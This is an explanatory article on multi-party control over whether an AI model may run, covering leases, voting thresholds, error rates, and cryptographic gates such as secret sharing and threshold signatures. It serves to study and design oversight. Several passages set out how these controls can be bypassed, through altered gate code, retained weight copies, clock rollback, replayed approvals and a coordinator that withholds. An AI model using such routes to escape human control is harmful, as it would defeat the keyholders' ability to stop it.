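# Shared control by several parties over whether an AI system runs

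## What it means for several parties to control whether an AI system runs

Shared control over an AI system's execution means that several companies, states or other bodies must consent before the system can run, and that enough of them can stop it by refusing. Usually one company trains a model, keeps it on servers it owns or rents, and switches it on and off as it sees fit. Under shared control, that decision depends on others, who may be the company's competitors or governments that distrust one another.

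"Shareable execution control" is Direction 25 of the twenty-nine research directions in Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), all of which might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. The proposal is to give each of several stakeholders control over some aspect of a system's execution, to help ensure that they continue to endorse its operation. A stakeholder is any company, state or other body with a recognised interest in whether the system runs. Critch and Krueger use "control" narrowly, for stop-gap measures when people can no longer understand or instruct the system well enough. Other directions in ARCHES address the separate problem of how the stakeholders should agree on what the system does while it is running.

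Critch and Krueger compare shared control to a hiring committee. A company typically rejects a candidate if one committee member objects strongly enough, partly because teams work better when nobody in them wants to leave, and partly because the objection may point to a problem the whole company would face later. They add that the analogy holds to the extent that the committee represents the company's needs. The analogy covers only the decision to start the system, because a committee votes once and the new employee stays. Critch and Krueger want stakeholders who *continue* to endorse the system, so each stakeholder's consent has to keep counting while it runs.

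In one example, an AI developer called the Alpha Institute worries about the risks that another developer, the Beta Institute, might take with a new AI technology. Alpha can offer Beta some direct control over Alpha's own use of the technology in exchange for similar control over Beta's use.

### Why rivals might agree to it

Critch and Krueger connect Direction 25 with two aims. One is to avoid races by sharing control. If only one party can control a powerful system, whoever builds it first decides how it is first introduced to the world, so competitors have reason to hurry and take risks. If several parties can control a single system, a developer loses less by coming second. Critch and Krueger claim only that this would relieve the pressure "somewhat", which seems rightly cautious because the front-runner has the least to gain from sharing. To address this problem, they suggest elsewhere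 in ARCHES that if a trusted third party could get two teams to agree in advance on who would probably win, the teams might merge on terms that give the likely winner slightly more influence. Such a merger would depend on successful bargaining, which no technical device can provide. Antitrust law is a further obstacle, since companies that share control of a product may also use the arrangement to collude.

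The other aim is to reduce idiosyncratic risk-taking, in which one group accepts risks for reasons the others do not share. For instance, one group might accept some chance of human extinction to further a political agenda. A disaster would hurt the other group too, so sharing control gives a second group with a stake in public safety a say over the system. Each group can block risks that only the other would accept, but risks acceptable to both can still go ahead.

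This works only if the groups differ. If Alpha and Beta have the same blind spot, a second key adds no protection against it. ARCHES lists groupthink among the pitfalls of governing together. It also warns that a larger group may find it harder to coordinate, and that each member may leave a shared danger for someone else to deal with.

### Consensus to stop, or a right to stop alone

ARCHES contrasts a rule that requires all overseeing stakeholders to agree to a shutdown with one that lets any of them order it alone. Critch and Krueger do not choose between the two and think different systems may call for different rules.

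Among five stakeholders, requiring consensus for a shutdown lets one keep the system running against the wishes of the other four, while a unilateral right to shut it down lets one switch it off against their wishes. Consensus suits a system whose sudden absence would do great harm, and the unilateral right suits one that might do great harm if it kept running. The unilateral right also fits the aim of curbing idiosyncratic risks, for which ARCHES suggests giving each member of a diverse governance committee the authority to start a shutdown.

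The design in Direction 25 also favours a unilateral right to stop the system. If each stakeholder holds a component the system needs to run, each can stop it by withholding that component, whatever rule the parties have agreed. A rule that requires consensus to stop the system needs a different design, in which the system keeps running when a dissenter stops cooperating. Many rules fall between these two extremes, and the choice among them has to take into account Critch and Krueger's warning that stakeholders might use a shutdown power too often or abuse it.

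### How this differs from a kill switch

Much of the public debate in 2026 has been about kill switches. Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, describe these as means by which an organisation can rapidly shut down processes that it believes are contributing to a harmful event. They call whoever has technical control of the switch the "intervention owner". Each level at which someone could intervene, from the chips and the data centre up to networks and software, has one or more such owners, and an owner need not be the company that developed the model. For a model on known servers the job can be easy. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, told Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*

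A kill switch lets its owner stop a system but does not take away anyone's power to start it. A company that owns the switch on its own model can choose not to use it, and Vermeer doubts that the incentives favour using one even where it is trivial to build. If a government owns the switch, it can stop the model without anyone else's agreement, but until it does, the company can run the model without anyone else's agreement. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it unclear who would pull the switch, what it would shut off and when.

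Under shared control, the system is off by default and runs only while approvals keep coming. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described to Hall a scheme in which each data-centre chip would need a message every minute "from the authorities", and the system would not operate without it. Control is shared only if several parties must contribute to that message, so that no single authority can send it alone. Permission that expires after a fixed time unless the parties renew it is a lease.

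### Weights, forward passes, keys and signatures

A model consists mostly of its weights, which are numbers set during training. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), they define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different aspects of its input. The weights are stored in files, which are very large for a frontier model, and anyone with access can copy them like any other data.

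To use the model, a computer turns the input into numbers, combines them with the weights layer after layer, and reads an output off the last layer. This computation is called a forward pass. A typical language model needs roughly one forward pass for each word or piece of a word it writes, so a long answer takes thousands. Running the system means performing forward passes, so a party that can prevent them can stop the system.

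Three tools from cryptography recur in the designs.

- An *encryption key* is a secret number with which a program scrambles data, so that only someone with the right key can restore it. Encrypted weights on a disk are useless to a thief without the key. Ordinary processors, however, compute on readable numbers, so in an ordinary system the weights must be in readable form somewhere whenever the model runs.
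- A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file of any length. Changing a single weight gives a different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice find two files that share one. The parties can therefore name the exact version of the model they approve without sending it to each other.
- A *digital signature* is a number that a signer computes from a message with a private key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Nobody without the private key can feasibly forge it, and it fails the check if anyone alters the message.

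An approval can then be a signed message such as "the model with this hash may run until noon on Friday". The execution gate is the software or hardware that checks the approvals and lets the system run only if enough of them are valid. A signature proves who approved what, but it can't stop the model from running without approval. That depends on the gate and on whether it can be bypassed.

### Two conditions for any design

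A keyholder is a stakeholder that holds one of the keys or components needed to run the system. For example, one model could have five keyholders: the Alpha Institute, the Beta Institute, each institute's government, and an independent inspectorate. Four of the five would have to approve each lease. The inspectorate is included because the institutes and their governments may all have their own reasons to want the model running.

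Call any group of keyholders acting together a coalition. The run threshold, written *k* of *n*, is the number *k* of the *n* keyholders whose approval the system needs, here four of five. The stop threshold *s* is the number whose refusal or order is enough to stop it. A working design has to meet two conditions:

- **Run condition:** no coalition of fewer than *k* keyholders can run the system.
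- **Halt condition:** any coalition of *s* keyholders can halt it.

In the example, Alpha, Beta and Alpha's government must not be able to run even a single forward pass of the model by acting together. Any two keyholders can stop the model by refusing to approve the next lease, since the three remaining approvals would be too few to renew it.

Both conditions concern what the keyholders can do. If the five sign a treaty but the model stays on Alpha's servers under Alpha's administrators, the design meets neither condition, even if all five intend to honour the treaty. A design can also meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose the keyholders encrypt the weights and divide the key so that any four can restore it. The run condition holds until they first decrypt the model. After that, a machine somewhere has the readable weights in memory, and keyholders can't stop it just by refusing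 to use their shares of the key. Some other mechanism would have to force it to stop. Or suppose every keyholder has an inspector beside the data centre's main power switch. Any of them can halt the model, but Alpha can turn the power back on after the inspectors leave.

The research literature has mostly focused on unanimity, the case where *k* equals *n*. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines shared model governance as distributing control so that training or inference (running a trained model) can go ahead only if all parties agree. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposes a stricter requirement, that each party must consent to every forward pass and every backward pass (the computation used in training to work out how to adjust the weights).

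### The problem of the complete copy

A party that has readable weights, the code and enough computing hardware can run the model without anyone's permission, because no step in a forward pass depends on consent. If the execution gate is software, the party can delete the signature checks, and if it is a special chip, the party can use other chips. The remaining keyholders can then refuse every lease, but this stops only the official copy.

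A developer that hosts its model can limit its use, revoke access or discontinue it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer of an open-weight model, whose weights are published, can no longer do any of these things to a copy that someone has downloaded. Theft has much the same effect. A 2024 RAND report on protecting weights said that compromising them would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that the thief also skips the research that produced the model and can strip out its safeguards with relatively few training examples.

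Under shared control, the party most likely to hold a complete copy of the model is one of the keyholders, rather than a thief. If Alpha trained the model in the ordinary way, it had the readable weights when training ended. It can hand over a copy and delete its own, but the other four parties have no simple way to confirm that it didn't keep another. To close this gap, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that AI chips encrypt the weights during training. Several parties might then have to authorise the release of the weights jointly. The paper acknowledges that these measures would not prevent the lab that trained the model from misusing it internally.

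Another answer is to keep the weights in very few places, perhaps the data centre that trained the model and a few others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes this because monitoring a model's use requires monitoring every instance of it. Security at these sites would have to be extremely strong, and another party would have to be able to verify it, because insiders are part of the threat. Protection against the most capable states could take many years to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

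Two things reduce the problem. Running a frontier model takes a great deal of hardware, so a copy is of little direct use to most people who might obtain one, though this hardly constrains Alpha, Beta or their governments. A model can also be altered so that it works properly only with a secret access key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) reports that without the key, such a model's accuracy falls to near-random guessing, so a stolen file is not a complete copy. But adapting a locked model to a new domain often breaks the lock and restores full access, and a keyholder who has both the file and the access key is in the same position as Alpha was.

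### The families of mechanism

The simplest mechanism in ARCHES is a computer that runs a program only after several users have entered their passwords. Digital signatures do this better, and the parties can split a single signing key so that it works only when enough of them take part. Hardware can also enforce the check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys proposals under which a training run starts only when all the required parties have signed. A secure enclave, a part of a processor designed to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner, could hold the readable weights where no keyholder can reach them. Other methods aim to leave no readable copy of the weights in any one place. In secure multi-party computation, the parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to one another, so each can hold a share of every weight that looks meaningless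 on its own. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, and the keyholders share the key that unlocks the results. Model splitting gives each party a different part of the weights, so that all must take part in each forward pass. The parties can also keep components in physically separate places, which Critch and Krueger suggest for stakeholders who do not want to rely on cryptography alone.

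## How many parties must agree to run the system and how many can stop it

When a model runs on leases, the run threshold also fixes the stop threshold. Suppose *r* of the *n* keyholders refuse to renew a lease. That leaves *n* − *r* approvals, and the model stops if this is fewer than *k*, the number it needs. The smallest number of refusals that stops it is therefore:

*s* = *n* − *k* + 1

If four of five parties must approve before the model can run, two refusals stop it. If all five must approve, one refusal stops it, and if only three must approve, it takes three refusals. With *n* parties, the number of approvals needed to run the model and the number of refusals needed to stop it always add up to *n* + 1, so requiring more approvals means that fewer refusals can stop the model.

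### What silence counts as

This arithmetic holds for a default-stop design, in which the model is off unless enough keyholders approve. In a default-run design, the keyholders start the model once and it keeps running until *s* of them order it to stop. The parties can choose the two thresholds separately. They might require four approvals to start and three orders to stop, so that two objectors could block the start but couldn't halt the model once it was running. If they set both thresholds at two, Alpha and its government could restart the model every time Beta and its government stopped it, so the parties would need a rule about whose order prevails.

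The designs differ most when a keyholder does nothing.

| Event | Default-stop, four of five must approve | Default-run, two orders stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder stays silent | Silence counts as a refusal, so one more refusal stops the model | Silence counts as consent, so two others must order the stop |
| One keyholder loses its connection | Same as silence, even if it wants the model to run | Same as silence, even if it wants the model to stop |
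| Every connection fails | The model stops when the lease ends | The model keeps running and nobody can stop it remotely |
| One keyholder is permanently gone | All four survivors must approve, so any one can stop the model | Two of the four survivors must order the stop |
| Two keyholders are permanently gone | The model can't run | Two of the three survivors must order the stop |

When a keyholder dies, a default-stop system becomes easier to halt, and a second death stops it permanently unless the parties have agreed on how to replace keyholders. The parties could drop the dead keyholder from the count and require approval from three of the remaining four, so that stopping the system still takes two. But anyone who can declare a keyholder dead can lower the number of approvals needed to run the model, so all four remaining keyholders should have to agree to that declaration.

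The two defaults are also vulnerable to different kinds of sabotage. Under default-stop, someone who wants the model off can cut two keyholders' connections and wait for the lease to end. Under default-run, someone who wants the model to stay on has to cut off four keyholders, because any two who can still send orders can stop it.

### Needless stops and missed stops

Any threshold allows two kinds of error. The keyholders may stop a model that is safe, or fail to stop one that has become dangerous. Let *f* be the chance that a keyholder refuses by mistake when the model is safe, and *d* the chance that it notices a real danger and refuses. If the keyholders judge independently, the number of refusals follows a binomial distribution:

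P(needless stop) = the sum, for *i* from *s* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) × *f*^*i* × (1 − *f*)^(*n* − *i*)

P(missed stop) = the sum, for *i* from 0 to *s* − 1, of C(*n*, *i*) × *d*^*i* × (1 − *d*)^(*n* − *i*)

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* keyholders out of *n*. In this example, each of the five keyholders has a 2% chance of a false alarm in any lease and an 80% chance of noticing a real danger. With a stop threshold of two, a needless stop requires at least two false alarms. The chance of none is 0.98^5, or 90.4%, and the chance of exactly one is 5 × 0.02 × 0.98^4, or 9.2%, which leaves a 0.38% chance of a needless stop. The calculation is the same for the other thresholds.

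| Refusals that stop the model (*s*) | Approvals needed to run it (*k*) | Needless stops | Missed stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.38% | 0.67% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.008% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.00008% | 26% |
| 5 | 1 | under 0.000001% | 67% |

If stopping takes all five, the keyholders miss two dangers in three, although each of them alone would miss only one in five.

With weekly leases and fresh, independent judgements each week, a stop threshold of one would produce about five needless stops a year, and a threshold of two about one every five years. If the keyholders miss a danger that lasts, they have another chance to notice it at the next renewal. That helps only if the harm hasn't already happened and the keyholders don't miss the danger again for the same reason.

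### Two out of three in industrial safety systems

Engineers have faced this choice for decades in chemical plants and refineries, where safety shutdown systems use sensors that vote on whether to stop the process. They write "2oo3", for two out of three, when two of three sensors must vote to stop. The first number is the stop threshold, so the five keyholders' rule is 2oo5. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) uses the same example, in which two of five sensors can stop a plant, so at least four must give no false alarm to keep it running.

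The usual wiring stops the plant by default. Current flows through the circuit during normal operation, and losing it shuts the plant down, so a broken wire has the same effect as a vote to stop. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a guide from an engineering consultancy, compares the common arrangements using an illustrative sensor that misses 3.3% of real emergencies. If either of two such sensors can stop the plant, the pair misses only 0.14%, but false stops double. If both must agree, false stops become about 1,500 times rarer than with one sensor, but misses double to 6.6%. If any two of three sensors can stop the plant, they miss 0.43%, and false stops are about 500 times rarer than with one sensor. This arrangement is popular because it beats a single sensor on both counts, though it misses three times as many emergencies as letting either of two sensors stop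 the plant.

False stops can reduce safety as well as output. Ye points out that operators who lose trust in a shutdown system may bypass it, and that every restart is another chance for human error. Keyholders worn out by false alarms could also try to avoid the checks, for example by agreeing to much longer leases.

The very low rates of false stops depend on the assumption that no two parties ever fail from a shared cause, which suits sensors better than institutions. Kenexis' figures match Ye's formulas under that assumption if engineers also repair a faulty sensor within 72 hours. If just 1% of the sensors' false alarms had a shared cause, Ye's formulas would give a rate of false stops about six times higher under two-out-of-three voting.

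### Errors that keyholders share

In practice, shared causes can account for most of the risk that a shutdown system fails. Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability Study*, analysed the emergency shutdown systems of American Westinghouse reactors using operating data from 1984 to 1995. They estimated that the automatic system would fail about twice in 100,000 demands, and that about 95% of this risk came from several components failing together. Almost half came from a pair of circuit cards, one in each of two parallel channels. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant while it was shut down. The estimated risk fell by about 75% when they included the operator's ability to shut the reactor down by hand, mainly because the manual signal doesn't pass through those cards.

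Keyholders can share a cause of error too, since they may all read the same monitoring report, trust the same safety test or hire from the same small group of experts. Suppose that in one lease in ten all five rely on a single report and reach the same verdict, while in the other nine they judge independently as before. With a stop threshold of two, missed stops rise from 0.67% to 2.6% (0.9 × 0.67% + 0.1 × 20%), and needless stops rise from 0.38% to 0.55%. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also warns that a shared fault can set off a safety system when nothing is wrong.

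Lowering the stop threshold can't fix this. Even if one refusal were enough to stop the system, missed stops would be 2.0% instead of 0.03%, because nobody refuses when the shared report is wrongly reassuring. Adding keyholders who read the same report wouldn't help either. If all five always relied on it, every threshold would give 2% needless stops and 20% missed ones, the same as with one keyholder.

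The Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* count multiple failures caused by a single occurrence as one failure. By that standard, two keyholders who rely on the same evidence count as one check. Giving the inspectorate its own tests and its own access to the model could improve safety more than changing the number of keyholders who must agree.

### Which threshold is best

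The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, analyse the simplest case, an organisation of two people who judge whether projects are good or bad. If either can approve a project alone, and each independently approves with probability *p*, the project goes ahead with probability *p*(2 − *p*). If both must approve, the probability is *p*². The first arrangement accepts more bad projects, and the second rejects more good ones. Sah and Stiglitz choose between them by looking at the projects on which the two people disagree. If these are worth doing on average, one approval should be enough; otherwise both people should have to approve.

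The same test works for five keyholders, with each lease as a project. In the example, exactly one keyholder refuses in 9.2% of safe leases and 0.64% of dangerous ones. A lone refusal is about 14 times more likely when the model is safe, because the other keyholders would probably have noticed a real danger too. Exactly two keyholders refuse in 0.38% of safe leases and 5.1% of dangerous ones, so two refusals are about 14 times more likely when the danger is real.

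The number of refusals that should stop the system also depends on how common dangers are and how much harm they do. Suppose that one lease in a thousand is dangerous, and that a needless stop loses only the benefit of that lease. A stop threshold of two refusals is then best if running through a danger does between about 74 and 14,400 times as much harm as a safe lease does good. Below that range the threshold should be three or more, and above it one refusal should be enough.

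The upper end matters because ARCHES is concerned with human extinction, a far greater loss than 14,400 ordinary weeks of running a model. On this calculation alone, each keyholder should be able to stop the model. But that would mean five needless stops a year, and such overuse, which Critch and Krueger warn of, could make the system not worth sharing. If Alpha and Beta then went back to building separate models, the strictest rule would have protected nobody. The 14,400-week figure also assumes that a missed danger always causes the full harm, but the keyholders may be able to limit the harm if they catch the danger a week later.

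*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees of any size. A simple majority is best when members are equally likely to reject a good project and to approve a bad one, and the average project is worth nothing. A committee should require more than a majority to approve a project if its members are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one, and if the expected losses from bad projects outweigh the expected gains from good ones. The five keyholders meet the first of these two conditions, since each misses 20% of dangers but raises a false alarm in only 2% of safe leases.

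Sah and Stiglitz also find that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the number required should rise by less than the number of members added. For example, with nine independent keyholders and seven approvals required to run the system, needless stops fall to 0.06% and missed stops to 0.03%, both far below the figures for four of five. But a larger committee costs more, and nine institutions with truly separate sources of evidence would be hard to find.

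These results assume that the members want the same thing and differ only in judgement. Rival institutes may also refuse a lease to gain an advantage, and thresholds based on error rates do not account for this.

### When well-meaning parties can act alone

Even parties with the same aims can take harmful actions if each is free to act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. Each member wants to act only if the action does good overall, but has to estimate its value and may be wrong. The most optimistic member decides the outcome, because it takes only one to act. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody overestimates the value of a harmful action enough to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's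 curse.

In one model, each of *N* members sees an action's true value plus a random error. If *p* is the chance that one member mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the action's harm equals the standard deviation of the errors, each member has a 16% chance of misjudging it, and with five members the chance that somebody acts is 58%.

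The curse applies to starting a model. If each of the five keyholders had a complete copy, the most optimistic keyholder would decide whether the model ran. Requiring four approvals reduces the 58% to about 0.3%.

The same problem arises with stopping. Bostrom and colleagues show that the mathematics is the same, with the sign reversed, when any member can block an action that needs everyone's cooperation. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. If running the model would do as much good as the earlier action did harm, five keyholders with a veto each would block it 58% of the time. They would block it 18% of the time if it took two of them to stop it, and 3% of the time if it took three.

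Mistaken stops and mistaken starts differ more in their consequences than in the mathematics. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo the action. The keyholders can usually restart a model they stopped by mistake, whereas some of the harm a dangerous model does may be permanent. This is a reason to tolerate more mistaken stops than mistaken starts. The argument weakens as people come to depend on the model, because even a short interruption can then cause harm that a restart doesn't reverse.

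One remedy is for each member to allow for the curse when deciding. A keyholder's veto changes the outcome only if the other four have found nothing wrong, so the keyholder would assume this when judging how much weight to give its doubts. In one version of the model, four members who can each act alone should go ahead only if they estimate that the action is better than neutral by at least one standard deviation of the errors in their estimates. Another remedy is a majority vote, which in the model does almost as well as knowing the true value. Members can also share their evidence before deciding, though they may still disagree.

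Deferring to the others is also risky, because a lone objector may have seen something they overlooked. A single veto provides little protection if every keyholder dismisses its doubts because the rest seem satisfied. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. They suggest that acting alone may look better in hindsight than it was, because people remember successes more readily than failures. If a keyholder publishes its evidence when it refuses, the others at least have a chance to check whether it is right.

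### Unequal thresholds, votes and vetoes

The keyholders can also set different thresholds for the first lease and for renewals. If they require four approvals for the first lease and three for each renewal, two objectors can prevent the model from starting, but stopping it later takes three. The execution gate then has to distinguish a renewal from a new start, or three keyholders could present a new start as a renewal.

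The number of approvals needed to restart the model affects how many refusals can keep it off. Suppose two of five keyholders have stopped the model by refusing approval. If three approvals are enough to restart it, the other three can switch it back on, so keeping it off really takes three refusals. If restarting takes four, at least one of the two objectors has to change its mind. If it takes all five, each objector can keep the model off indefinitely, which may make keyholders reluctant to refuse when they have only a suspicion. A compromise would let any one keyholder pause the model for a day and require two to keep it off for longer. The others would then have time to investigate a lone keyholder's warning, and a false alarm would stop the model for only a day.

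Weighted votes give some keyholders more say. If the votes total *W* and running the model requires *q* of them, the model stops when the refusing votes exceed *W* − *q*. If the inspectorate has two votes, the four other keyholders have one each, and running requires five of the six votes, then the inspectorate can stop the model alone, as can any two of the others. With the earlier error rates, missed stops fall slightly, from 0.67% to 0.54%, but needless stops rise from 0.38% to 2.2%. The extra vote is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy unless the inspectorate is better informed than the others or less likely to share their mistakes.

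The stronger reason for unequal votes is that keyholders may act in blocs. Suppose Alpha always votes with its government and Beta with its own. Under the four-of-five rule, each bloc can stop the model by itself but the inspectorate can't, so the inspectorate's vote never changes the outcome. The inspectorate is there for the situation in which both institutes and both governments want the model to run, but their four approvals are enough without it.

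The parties could solve this by giving each group a veto, so that the model runs only with at least one approval from Alpha's side, at least one from Beta's, and the inspectorate's. If each side votes as a bloc and the three groups judge independently, missed stops fall from 4% under the four-of-five rule to 0.8%, while needless stops rise from 4% to 5.9%. But if all five judged independently, the group rule would do worse than four of five on both errors, with 2.6% missed stops and 2.1% needless ones. It would also let the model run on three approvals. To keep the threshold at four, the parties could instead require any four approvals, including the inspectorate's.

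## Passwords, digital signatures and split keys

The execution gate has to apply the voting rule that the keyholders have agreed on. In the multi-password program that Critch and Krueger suggest, the gate could store a hash of each keyholder's password, compare these with hashes of the passwords entered, and load the model once four match.

This gate would prevent an accidental start, but it has three weaknesses. First, the check is a few lines of code that count matching passwords, and whoever administers the machine can change them. An administrator at Alpha could lower the required number from four to one, or delete the check. Second, the gate receives each password in full, so anyone who records what four representatives type can enter the same passwords later without them. Third, a password isn't tied to a particular plan. The four that start a tested model for a week of medical research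 would also start an untested one for a cyberattack.

Digital signatures remove the second and third weaknesses. The first remains however the keyholders produce their approvals.

### Signed approvals

Suppose that each keyholder has its own private key, and that the gate stores the five matching public keys. To approve a lease, the keyholders all sign the same message, which contains:

- the hash of the model, so that nobody can substitute another version;
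- the identity of the machines, so that nobody can use the approval to run a second copy elsewhere;
- the purpose of the run;
- the time window, after which the approval is worthless;
- a one-time number, so that nobody can use the approval twice.

Before each lease, the gate draws a random one-time number and sends it to the keyholders with the proposed terms. When the signatures come back, it checks that they are valid, that they cover exactly the same message, and that they come from at least four different keyholders, because four signatures from Alpha should count once. It then hashes the weights it is about to load and checks that the result matches the hash in the message. It also checks the machines, the time and the one-time number. If everything matches, it marks the number as used and starts the model. When the lease ends, it stops the model unless it has received a new set of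 approvals.

The purpose is the hardest item to enforce, because a gate can compare two hashes but can't distinguish medical research from other uses. Stating the purpose mainly lets the keyholders hold Alpha accountable later. They can make part of it checkable by also approving the hash of the software around the model, including any limits on who may send it requests.

The gate also needs a reliable clock and memory. An administrator who can turn back the clock can extend a one-week lease indefinitely. An administrator who can also restore the gate from an old backup can make it accept the same approvals again.

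Before signing, the inspectorate has to test the model with the hash it is approving, because a hash identifies a file but doesn't show whether the model is safe. Even slight retraining changes the hash, so the retrained model needs new approvals. A keyholder also needs a signing device it trusts, because a compromised computer could display one message and sign another.

### Splitting one secret into five shares

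The parties can divide a single key among themselves instead of each holding a separate one. They might do this because the gate has room for only one public key, or because a single key decrypts the weights.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. If at least four of five keyholders must be present, the same method takes ten locks, one for every group of three. Each lock's keys go only to the two keyholders outside that group, so each keyholder carries four keys. These numbers are manageable, but they grow exponentially with the size of the group.

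Shamir's solution uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three a parabola, and four a cubic, which is a curve whose formula goes up to *x*³. If the secret is the height at which a cubic crosses the vertical axis, and each keyholder knows one other point on the curve, then any four of them can work it out together.

The calculation uses whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number, here 17, so that 20 becomes 3. Mathematicians call this working modulo 17. Suppose the secret is 11. Whoever sets up the scheme draws three more numbers at random, say 3, 5 and 1, and uses them to build the cubic:

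*f*(*x*) = 11 + 3*x* + 5*x*² + *x*³

The shares are the values of *f* at 1 to 5.

| Keyholder | *x* | *f*(*x*) before reduction | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| Beta | 2 | 45 | 11 |
| Alpha's government | 3 | 92 | 7 |
| Beta's government | 4 | 167 | 14 |
| Inspectorate | 5 | 276 | 4 |

The secret is *f*(0). For any cubic, the values at 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the value at 0 through fixed multipliers:

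*f*(0) = 4*f*(1) − 6*f*(2) + 4*f*(3) − *f*(4)

With the first four shares, this is 4·3 − 6·11 + 4·7 − 14 = −40, and adding 17 three times gives 11. A different group of four shares has different multipliers but gives the same answer.

Three shares reveal nothing about the secret. If Alpha, Beta and Alpha's government pool theirs, the formula gives 4·3 − 6·11 + 4·7 = −26, or 8 modulo 17, so the secret is 8 minus the share of Beta's government. That share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret. Because the other numbers in the cubic were chosen at random, all seventeen secrets are as likely as they were before the three pooled their shares, namely equally likely, and more computing power doesn't help narrow them down.

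They could still guess, and would be right one time in seventeen. Real schemes use primes so large that guessing is hopeless. One common signature system has about 2^252 possible keys, roughly a 7 followed by 75 zeros.

The method also handles unequal votes. In Shamir's example, a company's president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, and any three shares can sign a cheque. If the inspectorate has two of the six votes and the model needs five, the parties can make six shares, any five of which recover the key, and give the inspectorate two. To require the inspectorate's approval and that of any three other parties, they can write the key 11 as 5 + 6. The inspectorate holds the 5, and the other four share the 6 so that any three of them can recover it.

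### Who sees the whole key

The most direct way to use a split key is to put it back together. Shamir describes a company whose executives carry cards with shares of its signing key. A machine reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. He notes that the machine needs no protection against inspection, because it stores no secret between uses. It does need protection against alteration, because a machine altered to keep the key could sign all later cheques without any cards. Similarly, four keyholders who rebuild a key on a machine that Alpha controls may be consenting to every future run.

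A party can also gain by cheating when the group reassembles the key. If Beta's government submits 13 instead of 14, the group calculates 12, which is the wrong key. Beta's government knows its number was off by one, so it can correct the result and learn the true key, while the others have only the wrong one.

Threshold signatures avoid both problems, because the keyholders sign together without ever rebuilding the key. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, give a detailed specification of one such scheme, also known as RFC 9591. It produces Schnorr signatures, in which the signer calculates

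*z* = *r* + *c* × *s*

Here *s* is the private key, and *r* is a random number that the signer uses only once. Anyone can compute the challenge *c* by hashing the message with public values that depend on *r* and *s*. The formula uses the key only in multiplication and addition, so each keyholder can compute its own part and the parts can be added up.

In a simplified version with the same shares, suppose the challenge is 2 and the first four keyholders draw the random numbers 6, 10, 2 and 9. Each keyholder multiplies its share by the challenge and by its multiplier from the recovery formula, then adds its random number.

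| Keyholder | Calculation | Result (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 6 + 2·4·3 | 13 |
| Beta | 10 − 2·6·11 | 14 |
| Alpha's government | 2 + 2·4·7 | 7 |
| Beta's government | 9 − 2·1·14 | 15 |

The results add up to 49, which is 15 modulo 17. A single signer with the whole key, 11, and the combined random number, 27, would get the same signature, since 27 + 2·11 = 49. Nobody had to reveal a share, because each keyholder's random number disguises the share in the result. A different message gives a different challenge, so nobody can reuse these results for another lease.

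FROST needs two rounds of messages. In the first, each signer draws two random numbers and publishes commitments, which are values that bind it to those numbers without revealing them. In the second, a coordinator sends out the message and everyone's commitments, and each signer returns its part of the signature. Each signer multiplies its second random number by a factor that depends on the message and all the commitments, which blocks a forgery attack that worked on earlier schemes. Signers must then delete their random numbers. If a signer used the same one for two different challenges, anyone who saw both of its parts could subtract one from the other and work out its share of the key.

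The coordinator chooses the message and the signers, though it doesn't need a share and can't forge a signature. Connolly and colleagues leave each application to check whether a signer should approve the message. A keyholder that automatically signs whatever arrives in effect lets the coordinator decide for it. If Alpha is the only coordinator, it can also stop the model alone by declining to start the protocol, even though the agreed stop threshold is two. Connolly and colleagues note that the parties can do without a single coordinator.

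Every signer the coordinator picks has to finish the protocol, or that attempt fails. Suppose it picks the two institutes and their governments, and Beta's government drops out. The coordinator has to start again with the inspectorate in its place, even though four willing keyholders were available from the start. The coordinator can identify a signer that sends a false part by checking the parts one by one, but the surrounding software has to detect a signer that sends nothing.

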